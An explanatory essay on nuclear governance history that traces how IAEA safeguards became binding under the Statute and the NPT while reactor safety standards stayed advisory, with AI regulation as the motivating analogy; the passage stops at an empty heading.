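# Why nuclear safeguards became binding while reactor safety stayed a national responsibility, and which reasons apply to AI

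## What are safeguards and reactor safety, and how do their rules differ?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or "the Agency") is an intergovernmental organisation that opened in Vienna in 1957. Its safeguards inspectors check that governments are not taking nuclear material from civil power stations and laboratories to make weapons. Its safety staff write standards for preventing accidents at nuclear plants, and send experts to states that ask for them. Almost every state without nuclear weapons has signed an agreement that gives the safeguards inspectors a right of entry, but the safety experts have no such right. Each state licenses and inspects its own reactors, and the international standards and reviews are mostly advice. People who want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence often name the IAEA as their model, so it matters whether they mean its binding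 inspections or its mostly advisory safety work.

### The reactor, its fuel and the bomb

A power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, the rarer of the two main forms of natural uranium. When a neutron strikes such an atom, the nucleus breaks in two and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Operators keep this chain reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In most reactors, water carries the heat away, and steam drives a turbine.

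The fragments of split atoms are intensely radioactive and keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. An hour after shutdown, a large reactor still gives off about 1.5 percent of its full-power heat output, or about 45 megawatts for a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt even though the reactor is off, and radioactive material can escape into the air and water. Reactor safety exists mainly to prevent this kind of accident.

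The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, by spinning uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb makers want about 90 percent. Enriching to 5 percent removes about 120 of the roughly 140 heavier uranium-238 atoms that accompany each atom of uranium-235, which leaves only about 20 to remove on the way to weapon grade. By the industry's measure of enrichment effort, roughly three quarters of the work of making bomb uranium is done by the time it reaches 5 percent.

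Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, perhaps 200 kilograms a year in a large plant. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Separated plutonium can be used as reactor fuel or in a weapon. The Agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a first bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms.

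ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, then all at the IAEA, wrote in *International law and nuclear energy* that the materials and expertise for weapons are "often indistinguishable" from those for power and research. That is true of the technology as a whole but not of every item in it. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Agency concentrates its checks on highly enriched uranium, plutonium already separated from spent fuel, and enrichment and reprocessing. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power station gets less attention because it would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

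### Accidents and diversions

Reactor accidents are unintended. They come from broken equipment, human error, bad design, floods and earthquakes, and they hurt the plant's workers, owners and neighbours first, so a government has its own reasons to prevent them. Diversion, which means moving nuclear material from declared peaceful use to weapons or to an unknown purpose, is deliberate, and the government itself usually orders it. The people it threatens live in other countries. That government also controls the regulator, the police and the records, and it needs secrecy for the plan to work.

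A serious reactor accident is hard to hide. In April 1986, instruments at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. But the neglected maintenance or timid regulator that precedes an accident can be as invisible from abroad as a secret weapons programme. Fallout also crosses borders, and ElBaradei and his co-authors concluded from such effects that national authorities hold the primary responsibility for regulating nuclear energy, but that other states keep a "residual responsibility" for it.

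*Safeguards* are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material and facilities are not being used for weapons. *Nuclear safety* means preventing accidents and limiting their harm. *Nuclear security* means protecting nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage, typically by criminals or terrorists rather than governments. Different treaties and powers apply to each under nuclear law, though the three terms are nearly interchangeable in everyday English.

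### The Agency and who runs it

Member states govern the IAEA through two bodies. The General Conference includes all members, of which there were 180 in September 2025. It meets every year and gives each member one vote. The Board of Governors has 35 members and makes most of the decisions. It must approve every safeguards agreement before the agreement can enter into force, and it judges whether a state has broken one. It also approves safety standards. The staff, called the Secretariat, work under a Director General, currently Rafael Mariano Grossi.

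The early history makes it hard to believe that the rules differ simply because the two dangers do. Hibbs (2017) recalls in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* that people at the founding expected the Agency to inspect plants for safety much as it would inspect them for diversion. The Agency gave up that aim during the 1970s, though the physics of reactors had not changed. As early as the 1960s, the Secretariat had tried to make its safety standards legally binding, but the Board never agreed.

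### Four ways a rule can bind

Calling safeguards "binding" and safety "voluntary" runs several things together. A rule can bind in four respects:

- *duty*: the state has a legal obligation;
- *standard*: a fixed measure settles whether the state has complied;
- *inspection*: outsiders have a right to come and check;
- *consequence*: a penalty follows failure.

A speed limit binds drivers in all four ways. A law that only tells them to drive with reasonable care imposes a duty and perhaps a penalty, but its standard is vague enough to dispute.

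The comparison below covers the main legal instrument for safeguards and the two main ones for safety. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. A 1971 IAEA document, INFCIRC/153, sets the content of these agreements. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a 1994 treaty about civil nuclear power plants. The IAEA safety standards are the Agency's own codes and guides. The last column describes how these standards apply to plants that the Agency has not helped to build or run.

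| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Convention on Nuclear Safety | IAEA safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Binding: accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material | Binding: regulate nuclear power plants and report to the other parties | Advisory |
| **Standard** | Binding and detailed: set forms of accounts, reports and measurement | Binding but general: aims without figures | Detailed but advisory |
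| **Inspection** | By right | None at plants; parties review one another's reports | By invitation |
| **Consequence** | Board can find a breach, cut assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council | None beyond criticism and encouragement | None |

Reactor safety does have binding law. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) reasonably describes the Convention as the key "legally binding instrument for nuclear safety". Its parties must pass the laws and take the regulatory and administrative steps that its articles call for, and must report on what they have done. World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety* lists the subjects it covers, which range from the siting, design and operation of plants to funding, staff and emergency planning. But the Convention sets no numerical safety limits, such as a maximum probability for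 a core melt, so a party that regulates weakly can still claim to have taken the "appropriate steps" that the text repeatedly calls for.

The IAEA has also issued detailed safety rules, which by 1995 included codes of practice in five areas, from the organisation of regulators to quality assurance, and more than 60 guides on how to apply them, according to ElBaradei and his co-authors. Many national regulators drew on these when they wrote their own rules. The IAEA's rules bind a state only when it takes IAEA assistance, because it then signs an agreement that applies them to the assisted project.

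IAEA safeguards rules, like its safety standards, bind a state only after it signs an agreement. In a safeguards document that predates the NPT, the IAEA stated that the document's provisions would become legally binding only when a safeguards agreement entered into force, and only to the extent that the agreement incorporated them. The NPT obliges almost every state without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement, whereas a state has to sign a safety agreement only if it wants the Agency's help. International safety standards can also be binding. ElBaradei and his co-authors note that those of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, are mandatory.

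Safeguards and reactor safety differ most in inspection. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the Agency's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals. Nobody does anything like this for reactor safety. The Agency's experts visit plants and regulators only at the state's request, and their findings are recommendations. As Hibbs points out, governments that export reactors routinely press newcomers to host such missions, and a public that hears of a refusal may suspect that its government is hiding something. The state still has the final say.

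Under the Convention, the parties check on one another by submitting national reports every three years or so, exchanging written questions and meeting in Vienna to discuss the answers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), from the meeting that April, records 5,481 written questions, all but 79 of which were answered. This is a serious exchange among experts, but 13 parties sent no report, although the treaty requires one, and 11 did not attend. In response, the meeting "highly encouraged" parties to take part. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their failure to report is little evidence of how reactors are run, but it shows that very little happens to a party that ignores a binding duty under this treaty.

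The safeguards column makes the consequences of a breach look stronger than they are, though. There is no fixed penalty. The Board has to decide that a breach has occurred, and any sanctions are up to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Safeguards do have a set route from an inspector's finding to a political decision, which the Convention lacks.

### Who is under which rules

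According to the most recent full count, in the IAEA's 2025 report, 191 states had one of three kinds of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. The five weapon states, the NPT's term for those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), have made voluntary offers to put some civil facilities under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that cover only particular items, according to the IAEA's results for 2024. The other 183 states had comprehensive agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives 182 comprehensive agreements for 2024, probably because the Agency's annual results leave out North Korea, where its inspectors cannot work.

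A second instrument goes further. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, gives inspectors wider information and access, and it binds only states that accept it. By the Agency's count, 144 states had one in force in June 2025, including 138 with comprehensive agreements. (The other six are the weapon states and India.)

Very few states lack a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed four at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan, which is not an NPT party. Guinea and Somalia each brought a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA Board that June. That would make 185 comprehensive agreements, 140 of them with an Additional Protocol.

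Many members of both the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the safeguards system have little to regulate or inspect. The Convention had 98 parties in April 2026, 97 states and Euratom, but only 37 had nuclear power plants, counting those under construction or permanently shut down. In June 2025, 99 states had a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual safeguards obligations while a state has little or no nuclear material. For 13 of these states, which had an older version of the protocol, the Agency had no usable right to verify anything and had stopped drawing safeguards conclusions.

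The Convention and safeguards differ most in how they apply to nuclear-armed states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all belong to the Convention and have the same duties under it as every other party, but they accept safeguards at home voluntarily. India and Pakistan are also parties, with only partial safeguards. Iran, by contrast, has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since the 1970s and has built a power reactor at Bushehr, but it is not among the 98 parties to the Convention.

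## Did the IAEA's founding Statute treat the two differently?

The IAEA's founding Statute treats safeguards and safety only slightly differently. The Agency can impose either set of rules on a state only when the state takes its help or asks for the rules to apply, and it can send the same inspectors to check both. In 1956 this looked like it would give the Agency strong influence, because the diplomats who wrote the Statute expected countries to come to it for reactors and fuel. Few did, so the Agency gained little power to impose either safeguards or safety rules.

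### Safeguards and safety in the text

Article II tells the Agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help to "further any military purpose". In Article III, which lists what the Agency may do, paragraph A.5 authorises safeguards and paragraph A.6 authorises safety standards, and the two apply in nearly the same cases. Both cover materials, services, equipment, facilities and information that the Agency supplies or supervises. Both can also cover a deal between states if the parties ask, and any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks.

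If a government wanted a research reactor through the Agency in 1958, it would send the Board an explanation of the project under Article XI. Before approving the project, the Board would have to consider, among other things, whether the proposed health and safety standards were adequate. The government would then sign a project agreement, promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting the safeguards in Article XII.

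Those "safeguards" include safety. Under Article XII the Agency may examine the reactor's design, but may judge only whether it would serve a military purpose, whether it meets the safety standards, and whether inspectors could apply safeguards to it. The Agency may also prescribe health and safety measures and require the state to observe them. If the state later wants to reprocess its spent fuel, the Agency has to approve the method, both to prevent diversion and to protect health. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone whose job involves the material or the plant. They check the state's accounts of nuclear material and whether it is keeping its promise against military use and complying with the safety measures.

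The penalties are the same too. Inspectors must report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must tell the state to correct the breach, and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can stop the assistance and ask for the material and equipment back. Read literally, this would require the Board to tell the Security Council about a laboratory that broke the Agency's radiation rules. Probably no one intended this, but the Statute contains no exception for such cases.

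So for an assisted reactor, safety rules were to bind in duty, standard, inspection and consequence alike.

The Statute treats safeguards and safety differently in ways a lawyer could argue over, but the differences do not reduce what the Agency may demand of a state that takes its help. Article II names the prevention of military use as an aim of the Agency and does not mention accidents. The Agency must also consult other UN bodies when it sets safety standards, which it need not do for safeguards. Some of those bodies were already working on radiation and did not want to give up the subject. The International Labour Organization told the conference that approved the Statute that protecting workers could not be the job of a body concerned only with atomic energy.

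Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American side in the negotiations, read the Agency's safety powers broadly in *Atoms for Peace*. On their reading, the Agency could regulate ordinary industrial hazards as well as radiation, and could hold a project to stricter rules than the host country applied to its own plants. It would then need its own inspectors, because it could hardly ask local officials to enforce one standard at the assisted reactor and another at plants nearby. They would still have left most of reactor safety to the state. They advised the Agency to insist on more than local law generally only where a hazard could affect more than one state, such as a reactor accident that contaminated a large area, or waste in international waterways.

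### Why joining the Agency bound nobody

According to Bechhoefer and Stein, a government took on only two duties when it ratified the Statute. It had to pay its share of the administrative budget, and it "should" share any information it judged would be helpful. All other obligations, including those on safeguards and safety, required a separate agreement.

The drafters did this deliberately, because no country would have opened its whole nuclear programme to foreign inspectors simply to join an international organisation. They instead attached the conditions to something that countries wanted. The Agency could not approve a project without a safeguards undertaking, so any state that came to it for fuel would have to accept inspection. States that already had fissile material, chiefly the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were unlikely ever to ask the Agency for fuel, so only other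 countries would be inspected. That inequality caused most of the trouble in the negotiations.

### From Eisenhower's speech to the Statute

In 1946 an American committee concluded that inspecting national nuclear programmes would never be a sufficient safeguard, and that an international authority should own or run all the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan based on this idea. In the same year the US Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. By 1953 there was little left for either policy to protect. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians.

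President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would pass it on for peaceful use. The plan, soon known as Atoms for Peace, was meant both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to draw material away from bombs.

The first American outline of a statute, which the State Department handed to the Soviet ambassador in March 1954, already provided for both safety standards and safeguards. The Soviet government wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also pointed out that the plan could spread the means of making bombs, since reactors produce plutonium. According to Gerard Smith, an American diplomat who took part, the US Secretary of State's own staff had to explain this to him. When the Soviets asked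 how the United States proposed to prevent this spread, the Americans could only reply that ways could be found.

Two years later, American officials were still looking for a method of verification. They considered "spiking" nuclear material with gamma-ray emitters so that inspectors could trace it, but this proved impracticable. A task force estimated that a single chemical plant of moderate size would need 40 full-time inspectors. A proven method of verification therefore cannot be the reason safeguards got into the Statute, because it was only developed afterwards.

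The Soviet Union at first stayed out of the talks, and the United States began drafting with Britain, France and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. It had invited the five because uranium was scarce and governments still thought everything else depended on it. The draft resembled a trading company's charter, with an Agency that would buy and resell nuclear plant and fuel under a "General Manager". In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India also joined, and between February and April 1956 the twelve countries produced a text close to the final one. The United States proposed the text's detailed inspection powers, modelling them on the terms it was already writing into its nuclear agreements with individual countries.

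India objected to the safeguards more than any other country. Its chief negotiator on the subject was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme. India argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries that had their own and did not need to ask for any. Bhabha also attacked the rule that safeguards would follow the material into whatever a reactor made from it, generation after generation. Under that rule, a country that took help once, to get started, might never be free of inspectors again. India objected most to the draft's provision entitling the Agency to dispose of the plutonium that a state recovered from its spent fuel. Bhabha complained that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board, dominate the countries they assisted. Several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonial rule. France sided with India on natural uranium,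 partly because it resented earlier American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb.

The United States answered that plutonium still had few peaceful uses, so a country that kept its plutonium "for peaceful purposes" would in practice be building a stockpile it could turn into weapons.

The Soviet Union had only partly changed its position. Its delegate told the 1956 conference that it was enough for a state to promise not to make weapons and to report how it had used the help. The delegate said inspection would make sense only as part of a general ban on nuclear weapons, and only if it covered suppliers as well as recipients. The Soviet Union did not inspect the countries it supplied, but it did make them return the used fuel, which contained the plutonium.

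French and Swiss delegates worked out the compromise. A state may keep, under continuing safeguards, as much of its recovered plutonium as it can use for research or in reactors that it already has or is building. It must deposit the rest with the Agency, which must return it promptly when the state has such a use for it. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. India had meanwhile secured wording that limited the Agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". Bechhoefer and Stein estimated that safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates, and thought that this settlement removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

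They describe no comparable fight about safety, although the safety powers were in the same article and gave the same inspectors the same access. India complained about control of fuel and about who had to submit to inspection. Safety measures may have seemed harmless because nobody could use them to take away a country's plutonium, or delegates may have been too busy with safeguards to notice them. Either way, the 1956 debate does not fit the idea that governments have always guarded reactor safety more jealously than their nuclear material. The safeguards provisions that delegates fought over now apply, in a much developed form, to almost every country.

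Late in the drafting, Thailand proposed letting the Agency apply its rules to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. The addition seemed trivial at the time, and some delegates called it naive because they thought no sane government would ask to be inspected. The wording went into both A.5, on safeguards, and A.6, on safety. It later became a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT, which obliges states to make the request. No worldwide treaty obliges states to request the Agency's safety rules.

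### One team of inspectors

A Preparatory Commission of 18 countries planned the Agency's first years while governments were ratifying the Statute. It expected the Agency to recruit safety inspectors, and in 1957 it suggested that "where possible, it would be convenient in practice" to combine their visits with safeguards inspections.

This was a sensible reading of the Statute, which provides for a single staff of inspectors to check both safety and safeguards. It was also practical, because one inspector could have used the same logbook for both. A reactor manager records fuel loading, refuelling and any unusual event, and needs most of those records for safe operation whether or not anyone is checking for missing plutonium. Within a few years, however, the Board decided to keep the two kinds of inspection separate.

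### The supplier that had nothing to supply

Members offered the Agency nuclear material, but almost none of it ever went to Vienna. The United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and pledged to match whatever other members gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20, and several countries offered natural uranium. The Agency never built a store for nuclear material or hired the guards the Statute provided for.

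Before the Agency opened, Bechhoefer and Stein warned that countries would have little reason to go through it if a big supplier offered better terms or less paperwork. The Agency might then find, they wrote, that "practically all feasible projects were being undertaken outside" it. The United States was already offering better terms. Under the Statute, states at first made their material available to the Agency for one year at a time unless the Board decided otherwise, which was too short for anyone planning a reactor. American agreements with individual countries generally guaranteed fuel for at least five years, and the United States had negotiated 41 of them by the time Bechhoefer and Stein were writing.

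Washington thus undercut the organisation it had done most to create. Many members of Congress preferred direct deals because they could decide who got American uranium and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. American inspectors could also enforce the conditions, whereas the Agency had no working safeguards system yet. The most damaging decision came in 1958, when the United States accepted inspection by Euratom in its member countries as a substitute for the Agency's. That shut the Agency out of the region outside the United States where nuclear power seemed most likely to grow. Sterling Cole, the Agency's American Director General, fought the decision unsuccessfully.

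The uranium market also changed. In the late 1940s and early 1950s the United States, Britain and Canada had bought nearly everything mined outside the Soviet bloc. By the end of the 1950s new mines had made uranium plentiful, and a seller who insisted on conditions could lose the sale. Canada asked France to accept safeguards on a purchase, and the talks collapsed. In 1963 South Africa sold France uranium without safeguards, at a third of the price Canada had quoted.

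Nuclear power also grew more slowly than people had hoped, which left fewer customers to compete for. The Agency approved many projects, but few involved a large plant or much material. Mexico and Yugoslavia got power reactors through the Agency, but in both cases an American company shipped the plant directly, and the Agency's part was a formality that spared the buyer from dealing openly with a superpower. The Agency gave developing countries experts, training and equipment through a separate assistance programme, and it soon decided that these did not count as "projects" and did not require safeguards.

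If countries had bought their reactors through the Agency, its safety standards would have been legally binding at plants in much of the world, with inspectors to enforce them. Without those sales, the Agency had no agreements through which to impose the standards. Safeguards could not spread through Agency sales either, but suppliers wrote inspection into their own contracts and then asked the Agency to take over the work, as the Statute allowed. This was how plants usually came under IAEA safeguards in the 1960s.

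Suppliers could have done the same for safety. The clause that Bechhoefer and Stein quote from American agreements concluded after mid-1956 committed the two governments to consult, once the Agency existed, on whether and how far it should administer the "conditions, controls, and safeguards, including those relating to health and safety standards". In practice, suppliers asked for safeguards. The most likely reason is that they worried about their own uranium being used in someone else's bomb, whereas a badly run reactor on another continent would mostly hurt the customer.

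## How did the IAEA give up inspecting for safety?

The Agency could inspect for safety only at the few projects it directly assisted. It gave up those inspections too, through a series of Board decisions between 1959 and 1976 that drew far less argument than safeguards did.

### From one draft to two

The IAEA was already treating safeguards and safety differently in its first reactor project. In September 1958 Japan asked for three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor called JRR-3, and Canada supplied it free. The Board argued for several days about the safeguards before approving them in January 1959, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. Safety was easier to settle. According to the IAEA's annual report for 1958–59, the staff studied the reactor, found the safety provisions adequate, and left the Japanese authorities to carry them out.

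Director General Sterling Cole proposed general rules in May 1959 to avoid a new debate over every shipment. His memorandum, the IAEA's *The Safeguards* (1959), followed the Statute in treating diversion and safety as parts of one system. Its "safeguards" included both measures against diversion and "health safeguards", which were meant to make sure that states met health and safety standards. A state would have had to submit its safety procedures for work with safeguarded material and get the Agency's approval before starting, so the Agency would in effect have licensed the work.

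The Board soon separated military use from health and safety. On 26 September 1959 it provisionally approved a set of principles that dealt only with military use. In January 1960 it sent these and the detailed procedures to a working group of experts from seven countries, chaired by Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute. The group's report, *The Agency's Functions Under Articles III.A.5 and 6 and XII* (IAEA, 1960), defined safeguards as measures against loss or diversion, with no mention of health. Under Cole's draft, the Agency would have checked reactor designs against safety standards. Under the Randers text, it would check only for military use and whether safeguards could work at the reactor.

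The Board approved a separate safety document on 31 March 1960. A week later it provisionally approved the safeguards text by 16 votes to none, with India, Ceylon and the three Soviet bloc members abstaining. The General Conference then debated safeguards heatedly, and the Board did not give final approval until 31 January 1961. The Agency therefore had general rules for safety inspections ten months before it had them for safeguards inspections.

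In June 1961 the Board adopted a further document on how to appoint safeguards inspectors and how they should behave. This probably explains why the IAEA's own history, written by the former Agency official David Fischer and published in 1997, dates the separation to 1959 and 1960 in one passage and to 1961 in another. The Board separated the rules in 1959 and 1960, and its approvals in 1961 completed the rules for safeguards.

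The IAEA seems to have separated safety from safeguards more because of the dispute over safeguards than because of any objection to safety inspections. The State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), a briefing for American embassies, described the first draft as long and complex, with features that several members, including the United States, could not accept. It reported that the Soviet bloc found the system too burdensome, scientifically doubtful and unfair to countries without nuclear industries, and that India largely agreed. None of these complaints concerned safety. Removing safety shortened the disputed text and let the Board approve the safety rules without waiting for the safeguards dispute to end.

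There was also a sensible technical reason for separate rules, because safety and safeguards are concerned with very different amounts of material. Under the limits the Board approved in 1960, safety standards could apply to a laboratory with about two millionths of a gram of plutonium, enough to be dangerous if inhaled. Safeguards began at 200 grams, roughly a hundred million times as much. But this was no reason to have separate inspectors, since someone visiting a reactor to count its fuel could have checked its radiation records on the same trip, as the Preparatory Commission had suggested in 1957.

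### Two inspections a year

The IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960) gave the Agency considerable power over the projects it assisted. If a project involved a significant radiation hazard, the state had to promise to meet the Agency's basic standards, which covered radiation limits, or others the Agency accepted as equally effective. The state had to report each year on overexposed workers and radioactive waste, and report any major incident within 48 hours of detecting it. Major incidents included any exposure above 12 rem, about six times the average yearly limit for radiation workers today. If the Agency thought a state's precautions inadequate, it could require others.

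The Agency's right to inspect was narrower. It could inspect an assisted operation at most twice a year, and only if the operation used more than a set amount of radioactive material or could expose someone to more than 3 rem in 13 weeks. Otherwise it could inspect only after the state had reported a major incident, or if the Board specifically instructed it to. The Director General had to arrange every visit with the state. The Agency also promised "great latitude" to any state whose own safety system it had found adequate, and left the state responsible for the safety measures.

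The Agency made only a few of these limited safety inspections, in the early 1960s, apparently using staff borrowed from its health and safety division. It never formally appointed a safety inspector, according to Fischer. Safeguards, by contrast, had their own division from July 1958, after the Board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to delay creating one. The Board also required safeguards inspectors to be full-time Agency officials and approved each appointment itself.

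The Agency did not appoint any safety inspectors, and the Board does not seem to have pressed it to. Two visits a year to a small number of research reactors and laboratories would not have needed many people, so a shortage of inspectors is a weak explanation for why the Agency gave up inspecting for safety. The Measures required the Board to review them by January 1962 and every two years thereafter, but the only revision the IAEA lists came in 1976.

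Governments' dislike of foreign inspectors does not explain why the IAEA gave up safety inspections either, because they disliked safeguards inspectors at least as much. Fischer writes that many governments were "taken aback, even shocked" by the idea that employees of an international agency could enter their most advanced laboratories, where they might disrupt the work or spy on it. The Board responded by restricting the inspectors. Under the 1961 rules, a state could refuse a particular inspector, was normally entitled to a week's notice, could send its own officials along, and could choose the inspector's route into and out of the country. These concessions weakened safeguards but allowed them to start. The United States and a group of like-minded governments had been working for safeguards since 1956, but safety inspections seem to have had no such sponsors.

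The safety staff mostly wrote recommendations at headquarters, and had issued eight sets by the end of 1961. They also studied a fatal 1958 accident at the Vinča reactor in Yugoslavia, and in 1960 arranged for foreign experts to evaluate DIORIT, a Swiss research reactor. Many similar evaluations followed. The Agency was becoming an adviser on safety rather than an inspector, though no one had decided that it should.

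### What the Board waived in 1976

In February 1976 the Board made this official. It replaced routine safety inspections of assisted operations with advisory missions, which the Agency could send only with the state's agreement. Fischer quotes a description of the Agency as having "waived its statutory right of carrying out routine verification". The revised text described the Agency's main aim as practical guidance and assistance, and allowed a state "considerable latitude" once the Agency had found the state's safety system adequate. The 1960 text had already allowed "great latitude" on the same condition, so the main change was the loss of routine inspections.

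The safety standards remained obligatory for Agency-assisted operations, as they are today. A state that got a research reactor through the Agency in 1977 still had to promise to meet them, but the Agency no longer had any provision for checking that it did. This also made the penalties unusable, because under the Statute the process for imposing them begins with an inspector's report.

In practice the Agency lost little in 1976, because it had hardly used its right to inspect for safety, and that right had never covered the many reactors that countries bought directly from suppliers. But it gave up a precedent, since governments had accepted in 1960 that foreign officials had a right to check the safety of their reactors, at least in assisted projects. The Board did not amend the Statute, so a later Board could in principle revive safety inspections for new projects.

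### Codes for power reactors

The Board had meanwhile faced a more important question about the standards for ordinary power reactors, though the Agency had no involvement with most of these reactors. In the early 1970s utilities were ordering 25 to 35 nuclear plants a year, many of them the first in their country. Governments were asking the Agency to assess the safety of projects at various stages of completion, but it had no general criteria for judging them.

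Fischer, drawing on an essay by Tadeusz Wojcik, describes two options. The Agency could set up a standing team of experts to examine each project, or it could get its members to agree on principles that any safe plant should follow and publish guides on how to apply them. It chose the second, and in 1974 began the Nuclear Safety Standards programme (NUSS), with plans for five codes and 47 guides. The codes covered government regulation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance. By the time a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the Agency had published all five codes and ten guides, and 39 more were finished or in preparation.

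In September 1974 the Board set out the plan in the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme for 1975-80 and Budget for 1975* (1974). The codes would contain "minimum requirements which must be fulfilled" for a plant to be adequately safe. The Board had also considered making the codes legally binding, but decided they could only be recommendations, except where the Statute provided otherwise. Its stated reason was that decisions on safety were "in the last resort, a matter for national authorities".

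This reason mostly restates the decision, because the 1960 Measures had already let the Agency overrule a national judgement about safety at assisted projects. The same plan argued more convincingly that a country could make its reactors safe only if it had trained staff, regulators who could evaluate a design in detail, and a working system of quality control. Written criteria could help these people but not replace them. Some plants would also need requirements beyond the codes, and experts would have to judge some matters case by case. A government could therefore follow every code and still run a dangerous plant, which makes safety harder to reduce to a rule than, for example, the amount of plutonium in a store.

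That is a good reason not to treat compliance with the codes as proof of safety, but a weaker reason against a binding minimum, since a government could have required more.

Some safety experts from Western Europe resisted the programme itself. According to Fischer, some people suspected that NUSS was a disguised attempt to impose American standards on the growing French and German nuclear industries. He calls the suspicion unfounded, but it probably affected how the Agency wrote the documents. Before drafting a guide, the staff had to collect existing national rules and practices so that the guide would be "fully representative" of them. Under the plan, a senior advisory group of about ten experts was to pay particular attention to this requirement. Governments also had three months to comment on each draft. A country with a strong reactor industry had little to fear from a recommendation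 that drew on its own rules, but a binding code might have favoured a competitor's design.

Lack of staff was also a reason, though a stronger one against the standing team than against binding codes. The plan listed the available "expert manpower" among the limits on what the Agency could do, and noted that judging projects one by one took longer and gave less consistent results. But the Agency could have made the codes binding without its own inspectors, because national regulators could have enforced them. Euratom's radiation standards already worked this way.

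The state of the industry was the best argument for binding rules. Reactors were spreading quickly through international trade, and many of the buyers were still setting up their regulators. The plan cited these facts in support of a common frame of reference, but they support a binding minimum at least as well. Governments without an experienced regulator most needed outside pressure, because they might ignore good recommendations that other governments would probably follow anyway. Even the 1960 Measures had recognised that an unsafe reactor could harm people in other states. Critics later said the Agency was not doing enough to get developing countries to adopt its recommendations.

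After the Agency had completed the series, its members reconsidered in the 1980s whether to make any of it mandatory, and again refused. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, 47 member states answered a questionnaire about their regulators. According to their answers, the basic purposes and functions of these bodies generally matched the NUSS recommendations. This suggests that the advice had spread widely without legal force, but the evidence is limited because governments were describing their own institutions, and a regulator can have the right functions on paper but lack the staff or independence to carry them out. The result also weakens one objection to binding rules, because if most regulators already matched the recommendations, a treaty with the same basic requirements would have required few changes.

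When experts began drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1992, they decided not to mention the codes in it. They worried about "petrification", meaning that a treaty would fix technical standards that needed to change as engineers learned more. The Agency had faced the same problem with its own projects, but under the 1960 Measures it could change its standards and then consult each state about updating its agreement. Amending a treaty among dozens of governments would have been much slower.

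## Why did states without nuclear weapons agree to be inspected?

While the Agency was letting its safety inspections lapse, most governments were promising to accept its safeguards inspectors under the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated between 1965 and 1968. The French atomic official Goldschmidt points out in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that countries had until then usually accepted limits only in return for help. The NPT opens all of a non-weapon state's peaceful nuclear work to inspection whether or not the state receives help, and exempts the weapon states' plants. Governments disliked that arrangement, and the inspection article took longer to settle than any other major part of the treaty.

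### What the treaty requires

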